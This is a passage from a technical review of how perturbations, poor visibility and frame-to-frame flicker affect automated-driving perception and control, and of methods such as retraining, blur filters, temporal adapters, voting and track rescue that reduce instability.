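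A network that steers more smoothly can still stray further from its line. For example, two networks might each steer a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m at 20 km/h. One steers 1° too far right in every frame, and the other alternates between 1° too far right and 1° too far left. Both have the same mean squared error on recorded video. On the road, the first car is 0.9 m off its line after three seconds, far enough to hit a parked car, while the second stays almost on its line. If steering jitter means the average change between consecutive commands, the first network adds no jitter and the second adds 2° per frame.

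Feedback can also limit an error. If the first network steers back by 2° for every metre the car is off its line, the correction cancels a 1° error at half a metre, and the car can settle there. The drift can instead increase the error by giving the network a view of the road that its training data never included. Recorded video doesn't show which will happen.

### Zoom, shift and brightness in two simulators

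*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested 32 image perturbations on two kinds of system. SegFormer, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel, processed computer-generated street scenes from the Virtual KITTI dataset. A version of DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands, drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it attempted ten roads at each of five perturbation strengths, for a total of 50 runs per perturbation.

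A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. For successful runs, the paper also reports driving jitter, defined as how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, as a percentage of lane width. Jitter therefore measures the car's movement rather than the steering commands.

| Alteration | Udacity: success | Udacity: left the lane / too slow | Udacity: jitter | Donkey Car: success | Donkey Car: left the lane / too slow | Donkey Car: jitter |
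|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 / 0 | 2.8% | 100% | 0 / 0 | 2.5% |
| Scale | 70% | 5 / 10 | 24.6% | 46% | 15 / 12 | 15.0% |
| Shift | 20% | 29 / 11 | 22.2% | 64% | 18 / 0 | 11.4% |
| Brightness | 92% | 3 / 1 | 12.2% | 96% | 2 / 0 | 10.4% |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 / 1 | 16.4% | 52% | 17 / 7 | 13.8% |

Scaling and shifting the image harmed driving far more than brightness changes did, probably partly for geometric reasons. As with DeepTest's shifted pictures, a network that steers to correct for the shift may be responding sensibly. But here the shift lasts for the whole run, so the correction never brings the road back to where the network expects it. The low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the network failed to recognise the road.

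Scaling often made the car too slow instead of sending it off the road. In Udacity, 10 of the 15 failures with scaling were timeouts. A test that measured only steering would have missed them because the fault was in the throttle. The running times need some caution, however, because the paper reports averages of 221 seconds with scaling and 324 seconds with shifting for successful Udacity runs, which are hard to reconcile with the 200-second limit.

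Brightness changes caused few failures but raised jitter to about four times its normal level in both simulators. A success rate alone can hide much of this jitter. For example, zigzag lines drawn over the picture caused no failures in either simulator but raised jitter in Udacity from 2.8% to 17.4%.

SegFormer's results were quite different, with an average IoU of 0.66 both on unaltered pictures and with changed brightness or contrast. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture, cut the IoU to 0.41 but left DAVE-2 with success rates of 96% and 100%. This is only weak evidence that offline scores are misleading, because the two networks have different tasks and were given different pictures. The comparison between simulators is more direct, since the driving task was the same. With colours swapped or inverted, the success rate was 24% in Udacity and 82% in Donkey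 Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect the gap arises because the simulators model the car's movement differently, one with tyre friction and the other with a simpler calculation.

The paper excludes scaling and shifting for SegFormer because the correct class of every pixel would have to move with the picture.

#### What retraining changed

The same study then trained both networks on altered pictures and tested them in simulated weather they had not seen. After one further pass through a set of altered pictures, SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog, from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, and from 0.663 to 0.718 in normal weather.

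While DAVE-2 drove through altered images, a conventional controller that knew the exact course of the road ran in the background and recorded the correct commands. DAVE-2 then trained on those commands. The table shows some of the results in Udacity, with jitter again taken from successful runs only.

| Simulated condition | Success, before → after | Failed roads, before → after | Jitter, before → after |
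|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% → 78% | 5 → 3 | 2.3% → 5.2% |
| Fog | 14% → 57% | 12 → 6 | 4.2% → 3.9% |
| Rain | 42% → 78% | 8 → 3 | 3.1% → 3.4% |
| Dawn | 57% → 64% | 6 → 5 | 2.6% → 4.5% |
| Moonlight | 21% → 78% | 11 → 3 | 2.7% → 4.0% |
| Darkest setting | 5% → 85% | 7 → 2 | 2.7% → 3.3% |

The 5% success rate behind the gain in the last row is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper describes 15 test roads, but the other percentages fit 14, and seven failures on 14 roads would be a success rate of 50%. The gain would then be about 35 percentage points, which is still large, instead of the 80 that the paper highlights.

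The retrained network succeeded more often than the original in every condition, but its jitter was higher in all but fog. Some of that increase may come from which runs were counted, since the retrained network completed roads that the original never finished, and those may be harder to drive smoothly. In normal conditions, though, it completed only two more roads than the original, and its average jitter more than doubled.

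Neither retrained network was compared with one that received the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. Retraining exposed both to new scenes or roads, and both improved in normal weather, so part of the benefit may come from more varied data rather than from the perturbations.

### Perturbations on a real street

In their 2026 road study, Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same approach on a public street, with the Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h. The route was up to 450 m long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked vehicles partly blocking the lane. One of the two systems was another network based on DAVE-2. It controlled only the steering and was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The other was Autoware Mini, a modular system that detects obstacles in lidar data.

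The researchers first ran the camera network on altered and unaltered versions of a recording of 3,840 pictures and compared its steering commands. Average errors were mostly small, but nearly every perturbation caused at least one error of more than 60° at the steering wheel. A slight change in colour balance had one of the lowest average errors in the study but still produced an error of 61°.

The alterations then had to run on the car's computer. At 30 frames a second, the software has 33 milliseconds to alter each picture. Brightness changes took about 2 milliseconds, but simulated fog and zoom blur each took almost 290, so neither could be part of the road test. Some snow models for lidar took more than 20 seconds per scan. The researchers replaced several weather models with simpler versions that were fast enough.

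On the street, the researchers started each perturbation at level 5, the highest strength, and reduced it after a failure. The study covers only one of the three gradual properties, brightness.

| Alteration | Average squared error on the recording | Largest error at the steering wheel | Result on the street | Steering jitter in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter | 0.07 | 128° | Completed at level 5 | 4.6 |
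| Darker | 0.56 | 300° | Turned too little at level 5, completed at level 4 | 8.2 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | 217° | Completed at level 5 | 3.3 |
| Histogram equalisation (a contrast adjustment) | 0.65 | 170° | Completed at level 5 | 13.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | Turned too far at levels 3 to 5, completed at level 2 | 5.6 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Turned too far at levels 3 to 5, completed at level 2 | 7.1 |
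| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges) | 0.10 | 76° | Collided at level 5, completed at level 4 | 5.5 |

Steering jitter in this study is the average change between consecutive steering commands, so the figures are not comparable with the percentages from the simulators. The results for darkening and brightening differ in the direction that the network's errors on the recording would suggest, but the results in the rows below them do not match those errors at all. The network completed the route with raindrops on the lens and failed with the high-pass filter, although its error on the recording was eight times as large for the raindrops.

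Across all camera perturbations, the average squared error on the recording had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate and 0.50 with steering jitter. Error on recorded video is therefore some guide to driving performance, but not a good way to find the worst cases. None of the five perturbations that looked most harmful on the recording were among the five with the highest failure rates on the road.

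The 119 test drives amount to about one for each combination of perturbation and strength, so most settings counted as a success or a failure on the basis of a single run. A second run might have changed some of the results. This variation alone would lower the correlations, even if the recording were a perfect guide to driving performance.

#### Disappearing vehicles in the lidar system

The modular lidar system gives more direct evidence of how unstable detections affect driving. With uniform noise added to the lidar points, the detector still found 94% of the objects it had found in the clean recording, but one drive ended in a collision after 10% of the route. With impulse noise, it found 96%, and the vehicle failed at all three noise strengths.

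During these drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw nearby vehicles disappear from the detections and reappear in consecutive frames. They suggest that brief misses were enough to cause collisions, and that repeated flicker kept the planner from settling on a stable path. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how long the gaps lasted or when they occurred. For nearby vehicles, they measured the share detected within 5 m, which was at least 94% in successful runs. Like recall, this share doesn't distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones.

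The lidar system mostly failed by colliding, whereas the camera network also turned too far, turned too little or swung the wheel so violently that the test could not start. The systems differed in design as well as in sensors, as one was a single network and the other had separate perception and planning, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the sensors.

#### Fine-tuning on the street

For the last part of the road study, the researchers made one copy of every training picture, altered by a random perturbation at a random strength, and trained the camera network on both the originals and the copies. They then drove with the old and new versions of the network three times each in five real conditions: normal, wet ground, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops.

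The new version completed all 15 runs. The old version completed four, three in normal conditions and one on wet ground. All three of the old version's runs in low sun ended in collisions, two of them within the first 14% of the route. Average steering jitter was lower with the new version in every condition except mud, where it rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

After retraining on altered pictures, jitter fell on the road but rose in the simulators, so this retraining does not have a consistent effect on smoothness. The success on the road is striking, especially since the network trained on artificial alterations and faced real ones in the test. But the car drove the same street the network had trained on. Like the simulator study, the road test did not include a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary pictures.

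### Confidence at the stopping distance

A stop sign allows a simple test of when confidence comes too late. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the distance a vehicle needs to stop:

reaction distance = s × r / 3.6

braking distance = s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the vehicle needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

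In every frame, they average the confidence of their five detectors, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average must reach 0.75 before the vehicle comes within the stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. They also compute the standard deviation of the five scores to measure disagreement. For example, if three detectors report 0.9 and two report nothing, the average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44.

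Detectors can agree even when they are all wrong. If five detectors all miss the sign, the average and the standard deviation are both zero.

In one simulated approach in clear weather, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the vehicle was less than 14 m from the sign. At 30 mph, the vehicle would travel 13.4 m during a one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign just as it began to brake.

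The simulated runs all used a stopping distance of 25.55 m, even in heavy rain. The vehicle would need about twice that on a wet road, so the requirement was too easy for the rainy runs, but several of them still failed it. The paper describes individual cases and reports that many other runs met the requirement, but does not give the share that failed.

#### The sun-angle case

Vassilev and colleagues also write that even small changes in the sun's height can strongly affect perception. They base this on a simulated approach to a stop sign with altered colour, contrast and texture. The simulator's settings put the sun straight ahead and 10° below the horizon, and the model's confidence rose and fell several times as the vehicle approached.

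They show no run with the sun at a slightly different height. The nearest comparison in the paper is another approach to an altered sign in clear weather, with the sun 75° above the horizon:

| Point in the approach | High sun (75°) | Low sun (−10°) |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 m from the sign | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lowest value before the stopping distance | 0.15, at 31.55 m | 0.20, at 28.55 m |
| Stopping distance, 25.55 m | 0.40 | 0.40 |
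| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Lasting recovery | About 8 m | About 8 m |

The two curves have much the same shape even though the sun's height differs by 85°, so the altered sign seems to explain most of the instability. Sun height did matter in the larger set of simulations, but these cases do not show that a small change was enough.

#### Two drives with a real camera

A test vehicle then approached a person partly blocking a real stop sign. A human drove, and the detectors only processed the images. At 10 mph, average confidence stayed above 0.75 from about 28 m to 12 m away. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 m and rose above 0.75 again at about 7 m, just before the calculated stopping distance of 6 m.

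The driver was slowing to about 5 mph, so the dip probably lasted one to two seconds. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a dip could make a vehicle stop braking, but that would depend on the rest of the driving system. A stop sign does not move, so software that had detected it clearly for 16 m could store its location. The test had no tracker or planner to do this.

At 25 mph, the detectors did not find the sign until the vehicle was within its stopping distance of about 19 m. Their average confidence reached 0.75 only at around 13 m. Remembering earlier detections would not have helped, because there were none.

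### A driving model that explains its plan

Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains it in a sentence, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested it on 1,996 recorded scenes, with changes that included reducing the brightness to 40% or raising it to 160%.

The average distance between the planned path and the path the car took was 2.00 m on the original images and 2.06 m on both the dark and the bright ones. But the model's explanation changed in 39.0% of the dark scenes and 31.9% of the bright ones. Noise too weak to measurably affect accuracy also changed 18.1% of the explanations, so some of these changes probably reflect the model's general sensitivity rather than the change in lighting.

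When the explanation changed, the new path differed from the old one by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. By the paper's definition, each difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the path, so these figures are larger than the shift at a typical point. If every point moves by the same amount, 21.8 m means a shift of about 2.7 m, which is most of a lane's width, and 4.1 m means about half a metre.

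The model planned once for each scene and was never tested on the results of its own steering, so this was not a closed-loop test. Each plan also took 8 to 15 seconds, far too long for driving a car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the explanations for consecutive frames to detect problems while driving, but they have not tried it.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a human has to be ready to take over. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as saying that FSD "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" and their software to detect and respond to the road ahead. It has no radar or lidar to use when glare or fog obscures the cameras' view.

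NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

In the notice for the new analysis, NHTSA (2026) counts nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured one. NHTSA alleges that the software meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor failed to do so and did not warn the driver appropriately. The analysis will assess whether the warning leaves "sufficient time to respond", according to a passage that Strong quotes in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*.

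Tesla has updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The true number of crashes may be higher because NHTSA sees signs of under-reporting, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the update.

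The investigation concerns a different problem from flicker. A system can have steady detections and still fail to register that its view has become too poor. Fog and low sun often reduce visibility gradually, but they can also do so suddenly, for example when a car comes over a hill. The crash counts do not show which happened in each crash.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars. Its tests traditionally use precisely controlled speeds and positions in good conditions, and a car can do well in them but not at night. The 2026 protocol for crash avoidance therefore adds "robustness layers", which vary the standard tests.

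| Group | What varies |
|---|---|
| Perception | The type and appearance of the other road user; rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity; darkness, sun glare and headlight glare; signs and other objects nearby |
| Decision and control | The other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position and direction; normal human driving before the emergency instead of a steering robot |

Test tracks generally check the decision and control layers. For many of the perception layers, manufacturers can instead submit data from public roads.

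Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how the layers that a test track can reproduce affect a production camera and a production radar. They mounted both on a saloon car and drove it through emergency-braking scenarios with another car as the target. Satellite positioning gave the true distance to within 2 cm. For each distance range, they calculated how often each sensor detected the target and how far off its estimates of the target's position and speed were.

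Darkness had by far the largest effect on the camera. In the dark, the camera detected the target less often and judged its distance and speed less accurately. Changing the target's direction also affected the camera, which detected the target less often between 100 m and 150 m and judged its distance less accurately at closer range. The radar showed only small differences in a few tests. In crossing scenarios, neither sensor detected the target early enough to show whether the layers made a difference.

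Euro NCAP intended the layer that varies direction to test control, not perception, but direction affects perception too. If a car brakes late after a change in direction, either could be at fault. This doesn't affect the score, because Euro NCAP rates the whole vehicle, but an engineer who has to fix the problem needs to know which one failed.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without more accurate sensors. Their measurements only partly support this, because they tested no control software and they describe the camera's decline at night as very significant. Radar may make up for much of that decline in cars that have it.

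The detection rate also leaves open whether the camera's detections flickered or the camera lost the target for one longer stretch.

### Gradual change or poor visibility

Most of this evidence concerns conditions that were poor throughout the run, and only some of it involves a gradual change.

| Evidence | What changed during the run | What stayed fixed | Did the system's output control the vehicle? |
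|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators | The view, as the car moved | The strength of the zoom, shift or brightness change | Yes |
| Street with altered pictures | The view, as the car moved | The strength of the alteration | Yes |
| Approaches to stop signs | The distance to the sign | Simulated weather and light | No |
| Alpamayo R1 | The recorded scene | The brightness factor | No |
| Tesla crashes | Visibility, in a way the crash counts do not show | Unknown | Yes, under a driver's supervision |
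| Euro NCAP sensor study | The distance to the target | The lighting in each test | No |

The approaches to stop signs come closest to showing an effect of gradual change, because the model's confidence fell and recovered even though the vehicle moved smoothly. But where something partly blocked the sign, how much of the sign was visible may have changed along with its apparent size.

A tester could check whether a system copes with the transition itself by driving the same route under three conditions: unaltered, at 40% brightness from the start, and with brightness falling from 100% to 40% over two seconds. If the car fails in both altered runs, darkness alone is enough to explain the failure. If it fails only while the picture is getting darker, the change itself must play a part, perhaps because the tracker or a network that uses earlier frames cannot reconcile them with the darker ones.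 Each condition would need many runs, with the darkening starting at different points on the route, because it could happen on a straight or in a curve.

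## How instability is reduced and what it costs

Engineers can reduce instability by changing the network's training, its layers, its output or its input, for example by adding earlier frames or a second kind of sensor to the input. Depending on the method, this lowers accuracy, takes more computing time or delays the reporting of real changes.

### Training on altered pictures

The simplest way to reduce flicker within the model is to add slightly enlarged, shifted or darkened copies of the training pictures to the training data, with the labelled boxes adjusted to match. This doesn't slow the finished network. But ordinary training scores each picture separately, without comparing the network's outputs for neighbouring frames, so it reduces flicker only as far as it reduces errors. This may be why retraining on altered pictures made test vehicles drive more successfully but not always more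 smoothly.

Broader training can reduce accuracy in familiar conditions. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained a driving network on country roads on dry summer days and tested it in a simulator built from recorded drives. It succeeded in every test there, but in only 60.6% of tests on city streets on a dry summer day. After they added summer nights in the country to the training, success fell to 98.3% on the original country roads by day and rose to 70.1% on the city streets. When they also added city days, success on snowy country roads fell from 99.4% to 94.1%. They added new recordings rather than altered copies of existing ones, so the size of the trade-off may differ with altered copies. A network of fixed size has to divide its capacity either way.

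### Blurring before sampling

Anti-aliasing blurs the values inside the network before a layer samples them. Without the blur, layers that keep only every second value respond unevenly to small shifts in the input.

In the earlier example of a thin pole, the layer kept 0, 3, 3, 0 before the pole moved by one pixel and 0, 0, 9, 0 afterwards. Suppose the layer first replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. It then keeps 0, 3.75, 3.75, 0 before the move and 0, 0.75, 6, 0.75 afterwards. The strongest response now grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3. However, it never exceeds 6, so the network gets a weaker signal from thin objects.

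Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, made the blur stronger in deeper layers, where they had found more fine detail. They also changed the step that sets negative values to zero, because it can bring sharp edges back after the blurring. Their version leaves positive values unchanged up to a learned limit. Above that limit, the output rises more and more slowly toward twice the limit. With a limit of 9, for example, a value of 10 becomes 9.95 and a value of 81 becomes 18.

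The next table gives their flip probabilities on ImageNet-P for the ResNet-101 classifier. MaxBlurPool is an older method that uses the same blur in every layer.

| Perturbation | No filter | MaxBlurPool | Depth-dependent blur and limited values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.15% | 3.70% | 2.26% |
| Rotation | 6.39% | 5.46% | 4.12% |
| Tilt | 3.96% | 3.37% | 3.22% |
| Scale | 10.85% | 8.41% | 6.98% |

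These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from a classifier that labels single photographs. Even the best version changes its label about twice in a 30-frame scaling sequence, compared with about three times without a filter.

The filter raised accuracy on unaltered pictures too, from 77.4% to 81.5%. Hossain and colleagues also searched for the most harmful shift of up to five pixels in each direction. This shift reduced accuracy to 61.5% without the filter and 65.1% with it, losses of 15.9 and 16.4 percentage points. The filtered network was more accurate in both tests, but it was no more resistant to the worst shift.

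Differences of about a point deserve little weight here. In a second table, all four figures for the unfiltered network are exactly one point lower than in the first, which looks like a misprint in one of the tables.

Too much blur makes the network less accurate and less stable. Widening the filter from three values to seven lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 76.2%, and lowered the share of pictures that kept their label after a diagonal shift from 94.1% to 89.0%. The deepest sampling step leaves a grid of only 14 by 14 values, so a filter seven wide spans half its width. Training took 22.6 minutes per pass through the data instead of 16.3, but the network needed fewer passes, so total training time rose by about 20%. The vehicle's computer also has to do the extra blurring for every frame.

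### Adapters that decide how much to smooth

The adapters that Dutson and colleagues developed sit inside a finished network and at its output. They blend each new value with the previous blended one:

sₜ = βzₜ + (1 − β)sₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the new value, sₜ is the blended value and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new value. With β = 0.25, if the new value jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the blended value is 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58 in the next three frames.

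A fixed β smooths real changes as much as noise, which delays them. The adapters therefore include a small controller network that compares the current frame with the previous one and sets β separately for each value. It can keep β low on a noisy image of a wall and raise it to almost 1 where a pedestrian steps out. A more complex version can also use values from neighbouring positions in the previous frame, so that the smoothing follows a moving object. The adapters don't use future frames, and training them leaves the original network unchanged.

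Whether smoothing helps depends on what is smoothed. In a network that removes noise from pictures, fixed smoothing of the inner layers made the output both worse and less stable. The network estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. Because the noise is different in every frame, an average over several frames does not match the current noise, so more noise stays in the picture.

#### Depth, rain and snow

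Dutson and colleagues tested adapters on image enhancement, noise removal, depth estimation and pixel classification. For depth, they used simulated indoor video, with 40 scenes for training and 10 for testing.

| Alteration | Relative depth error, without → with adapters | Instability, without → with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 0.070 → 0.070 | 9.89 → 4.73 |
| Missing frames | 0.065 → 0.050 | 14.17 → 4.91 |
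| Elastic distortion | 0.052 → 0.057 | 7.76 → 4.75 |
| JPEG compression | 0.057 → 0.065 | 7.32 → 4.92 |
| Impulse noise | 0.047 → 0.056 | 6.83 → 4.98 |

Instability fell to nearly the same level in every row, and much of what remains may come from motion in the scene. The depth error rose by 10% to 19% in the last three rows. The adapters therefore work best when part of the picture is missing for a moment and an earlier frame can fill the gap. Earlier frames add less when every frame has similar damage.

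One test used computer-generated rain and snow to compare adapters with training on altered pictures. The task was to remove noise and weather from the video, and the table gives picture quality in decibels, where higher is better.

| Method | Rain: quality | Rain: instability | Snow: quality | Snow: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.4 | 152 | 18.6 | 262 |
| Adapters only | 28.6 | 58 | 31.3 | 59 |
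| Retraining only | 32.2 | 71 | 34.3 | 67 |
| Both | 32.6 | 58 | 35.2 | 59 |

Retraining produced better pictures than adapters did, but less steady ones. Combining them gave the best or nearly the best results for both picture quality and steadiness, although only two of the ten video sequences were available for testing.

#### Keeping the output up to date

To keep the adapters from repeating old answers, Dutson and colleagues set λ, the weight of stability in training, to 0.2 in the tests above. When λ is below 1/2, the correct output always has the lowest loss.

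That guarantee is weaker when the network can't reach the correct output. In the example where the distance falls from 50 m to 48 m, the frozen network has a loss of 3.0 at λ = 0.2 and the jumping network has a loss of 3.8, so training on these three frames favors the frozen output. In a longer clip, the frozen network's error keeps growing, and its loss soon exceeds the jumping network's. An engineer should therefore measure how late real changes appear in the adapted network's output, even if λ is small.

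The adapters were trained on eight-frame clips but then processed whole videos. Under extreme noise, the version that follows motion was about 6 decibels worse than the other methods on sequences of hundreds of frames. Longer training clips reduced this gap. The depth adapters also did not transfer easily from simulated to real video, and none of the tests involved an object detector on a road.

### A vote over the last five frames

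Smoothing the model's output doesn't require access to the network. The software keeps an object's last five labels and reports the most common one. In the next table, C means "car" and T means "truck", and the object was labeled a car in all earlier frames.

| What happens | Detector's labels | Labels after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label | C C C C T C C C C C | C C C C C C C C C C |
| Three wrong labels in a row | C C C C T T T C C C | C C C C C C T T T C |
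| The correct label really changes | C C C C C T T T T T | C C C C C C C T T T |

A majority vote over the latest five frames removes a single wrong label. Three wrong labels in a row still appear in the output for three frames, starting two frames late. A real change also needs three of the five votes, so the software reports it two frames late. At 20 frames a second, this delay is 0.1 s, during which a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m.

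A majority vote over an odd number of frames n delays the report of a real change by (n − 1)/2 frames. A vote over 15 frames would remove runs of up to seven wrong labels, but it would report a real change 0.35 s late, after the car has travelled 7 m. Short votes are least effective during gradual changes, when correction is most needed, because the errors then often come in runs.

Delays can also add up. If the software applies the same kind of vote to whether an object is present, then passes the result to a tracker that requires three hits, the object first appears in the tracker's output in its fifth frame, a delay of four frames (0.2 s, or 4 m). If the vote and the tracker both work directly on the detector's output, their delays overlap and the total is only two frames.

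### Flicker rescue in Albireo

*Albireo* describes a rule that fills short gaps without delaying new detections. When the detector misses an object that already has a confirmed track, the software outputs the predicted box instead if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5 and the software has not already done this twice in a row for that object. A third consecutive miss removes the object, and a new detection resets the count.

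The confidence condition probably excluded no detections in the tests, because the detectors' own threshold was also 0.5 and every detection that reached the tracker already met it. The limit of two rescues was the effective restriction.

In the earlier example of a car with a slowly falling score, the detector misses the car in frames 3 and 5 and in every frame from 7 onwards. The rescue rule fills frames 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the car disappears in frame 9. The rule removes the flicker but delays the lasting loss by only two frames.

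#### Why the limit is two

The rule restores a missing box whether the detector failed or the object left. If a car has turned into a side street, the rule keeps a box around empty road for two frames. A limit of eight would keep it there for eight frames. In the developers' pilot tests, limits of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because old boxes stayed too long.

A longer limit can also fail when the object is still there. Suppose the predicted position of a box 36 pixels wide drifts sideways from the true position by 3 pixels per frame. After two frames, its IoU with the true box is 0.71. After five frames it is 0.41, too low to count as a correct detection at the usual threshold of 0.5.

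The limit also depends on the frame rate. The tests used dashcam clips at 5 frames a second, so two rescues covered 0.4 s. At 20 frames a second, two rescues cover only 0.1 s, so the developers advise setting the limit as a short period of time rather than a fixed number of frames.

#### What rescue gained and cost

*Albireo* also saves energy by skipping the detector on some frames and predicting the boxes instead. When the detector, YOLO26x, processed every frame, its average precision was 0.609 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Skipping frames lowered this to 0.577 without rescue, but with rescue the score was 0.617.

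Rescue slowed the system from an average of 42.5 ms per frame to 46.4 ms. A rescued object's uncertainty grows until the detector finds it again, and high uncertainty makes the system run the detector. As a result, the system skipped the detector on 19.3% of frames instead of 26.3%. It was still faster than running the detector on every frame, which took 50.9 ms, and used 14% to 18% less energy, depending on the computer.

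The boxes were less precise. Average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 3.7 to 4.8 points lower, depending on the detector, than when the detector ran on every frame. Skipping is probably the main cause, because adding rescue improved this stricter score from 0.407 to 0.433. The difference would affect software that calculates distance from the height of a box.

The system rescued at least one object in 61% of the frames in which the YOLO26x detector ran. This doesn't mean that most objects flickered, since a frame counts even if only one object in a crowded street was missed, and some of the rescued objects had really gone. The tests show better detection, but they report no measure of stability and so don't directly show less flicker. The developers do not guarantee the system for safety-critical use.

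### Whether several input frames help

A network that receives several frames can, in principle, learn which changes to ignore. Mallak and Maalouf compared driving networks that used only the current frame with others that used 16 frames. The networks controlled steering and throttle in the simulator, and each test lasted up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames a second.

The tests changed up to three conditions at once, chosen from road type, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user. The table gives average success rates for two transformers and two convolutional networks. The second convolutional network has a memory for earlier frames.

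| Changed conditions | Transformer, one frame | Transformer, 16 frames | Convolutional, one frame | Convolutional with memory, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61.0% | 100% | 59.0% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 60.5% | 40.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 46.3% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 36.9% | 39.2% | 39.4% |

The 16-frame transformer lost only half a point at the first change, while the single-frame one lost 36.7, and Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame networks as more resilient to that change. But the 16-frame transformer started 39 points lower, so it had far fewer points to lose, and it was no better than the single-frame one at any number of changes. It also declined faster between one and three changes, losing 23.6 points compared with 13.9.

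For a vehicle, the success rate in the conditions it meets matters more than how far that rate has fallen. By that standard, the transformer did better with one frame than with earlier frames added, and both versions took about 17 ms per decision. Earlier frames helped the convolutional network when one or two conditions changed, but they increased its time per decision from about 7 ms to about 17 ms.

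The 16 frames given to the network include the current one, so its 61% success rate in familiar conditions probably reflects a training problem, not a lack of information. The network may have learned to continue the car's recent movement instead of responding to the road. Using earlier frames had similarly mixed results for the bird's-eye-view detectors.

None of this tests gradual change directly. Each night run was dark throughout, and the success rate does not measure flicker.

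Better features helped far more than extra frames. When the single-frame transformer used features from DINO, a network pretrained on a large image collection, its success rate stayed at 82% to 86% with one to three changes. This took about 2.4 times as long, or 40 ms, which fits within the 50 ms between frames at 20 frames a second. Features from the larger model BLIP-2 raised the rate to 88% to 90% but took 2.4 seconds, in which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 47 m.

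### Camera and lidar together

A second sensor can detect an object that the camera misses, if the two fail at different times. If a camera misses a car in 10% of frames and a lidar misses it in 5%, both miss it in 0.5% of frames when their misses are independent. If low sun causes the misses of both sensors, both can miss the car in up to 5% of frames.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo, which combines camera and lidar. They injected each sensor fault into 100 simulated traffic scenarios and repeated each experiment ten times. A program searched for the most dangerous settings of each fault. They counted a safety violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running red lights, blocking other road users and failing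 to reach the destination.

| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios: camera | Violations per 100 scenarios: lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of position | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved out of place | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Brightness change in the lens | 0.5 | Not applicable |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo tolerated small camera shifts and brightness changes almost perfectly, even though the search program was searching for dangerous ones. Fusion therefore appears very effective against these two of the three kinds of gradual change. The results in the lidar column suggest that this is because Apollo relies mainly on the lidar to avoid obstacles. If so, fusion protects the vehicle from a bad camera but not from a badly aligned lidar.

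Lidar can't replace the camera for reading traffic lights, because it measures distance and shape, not colour. A reddish tint in the picture made Apollo mistake green lights for red, and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green.

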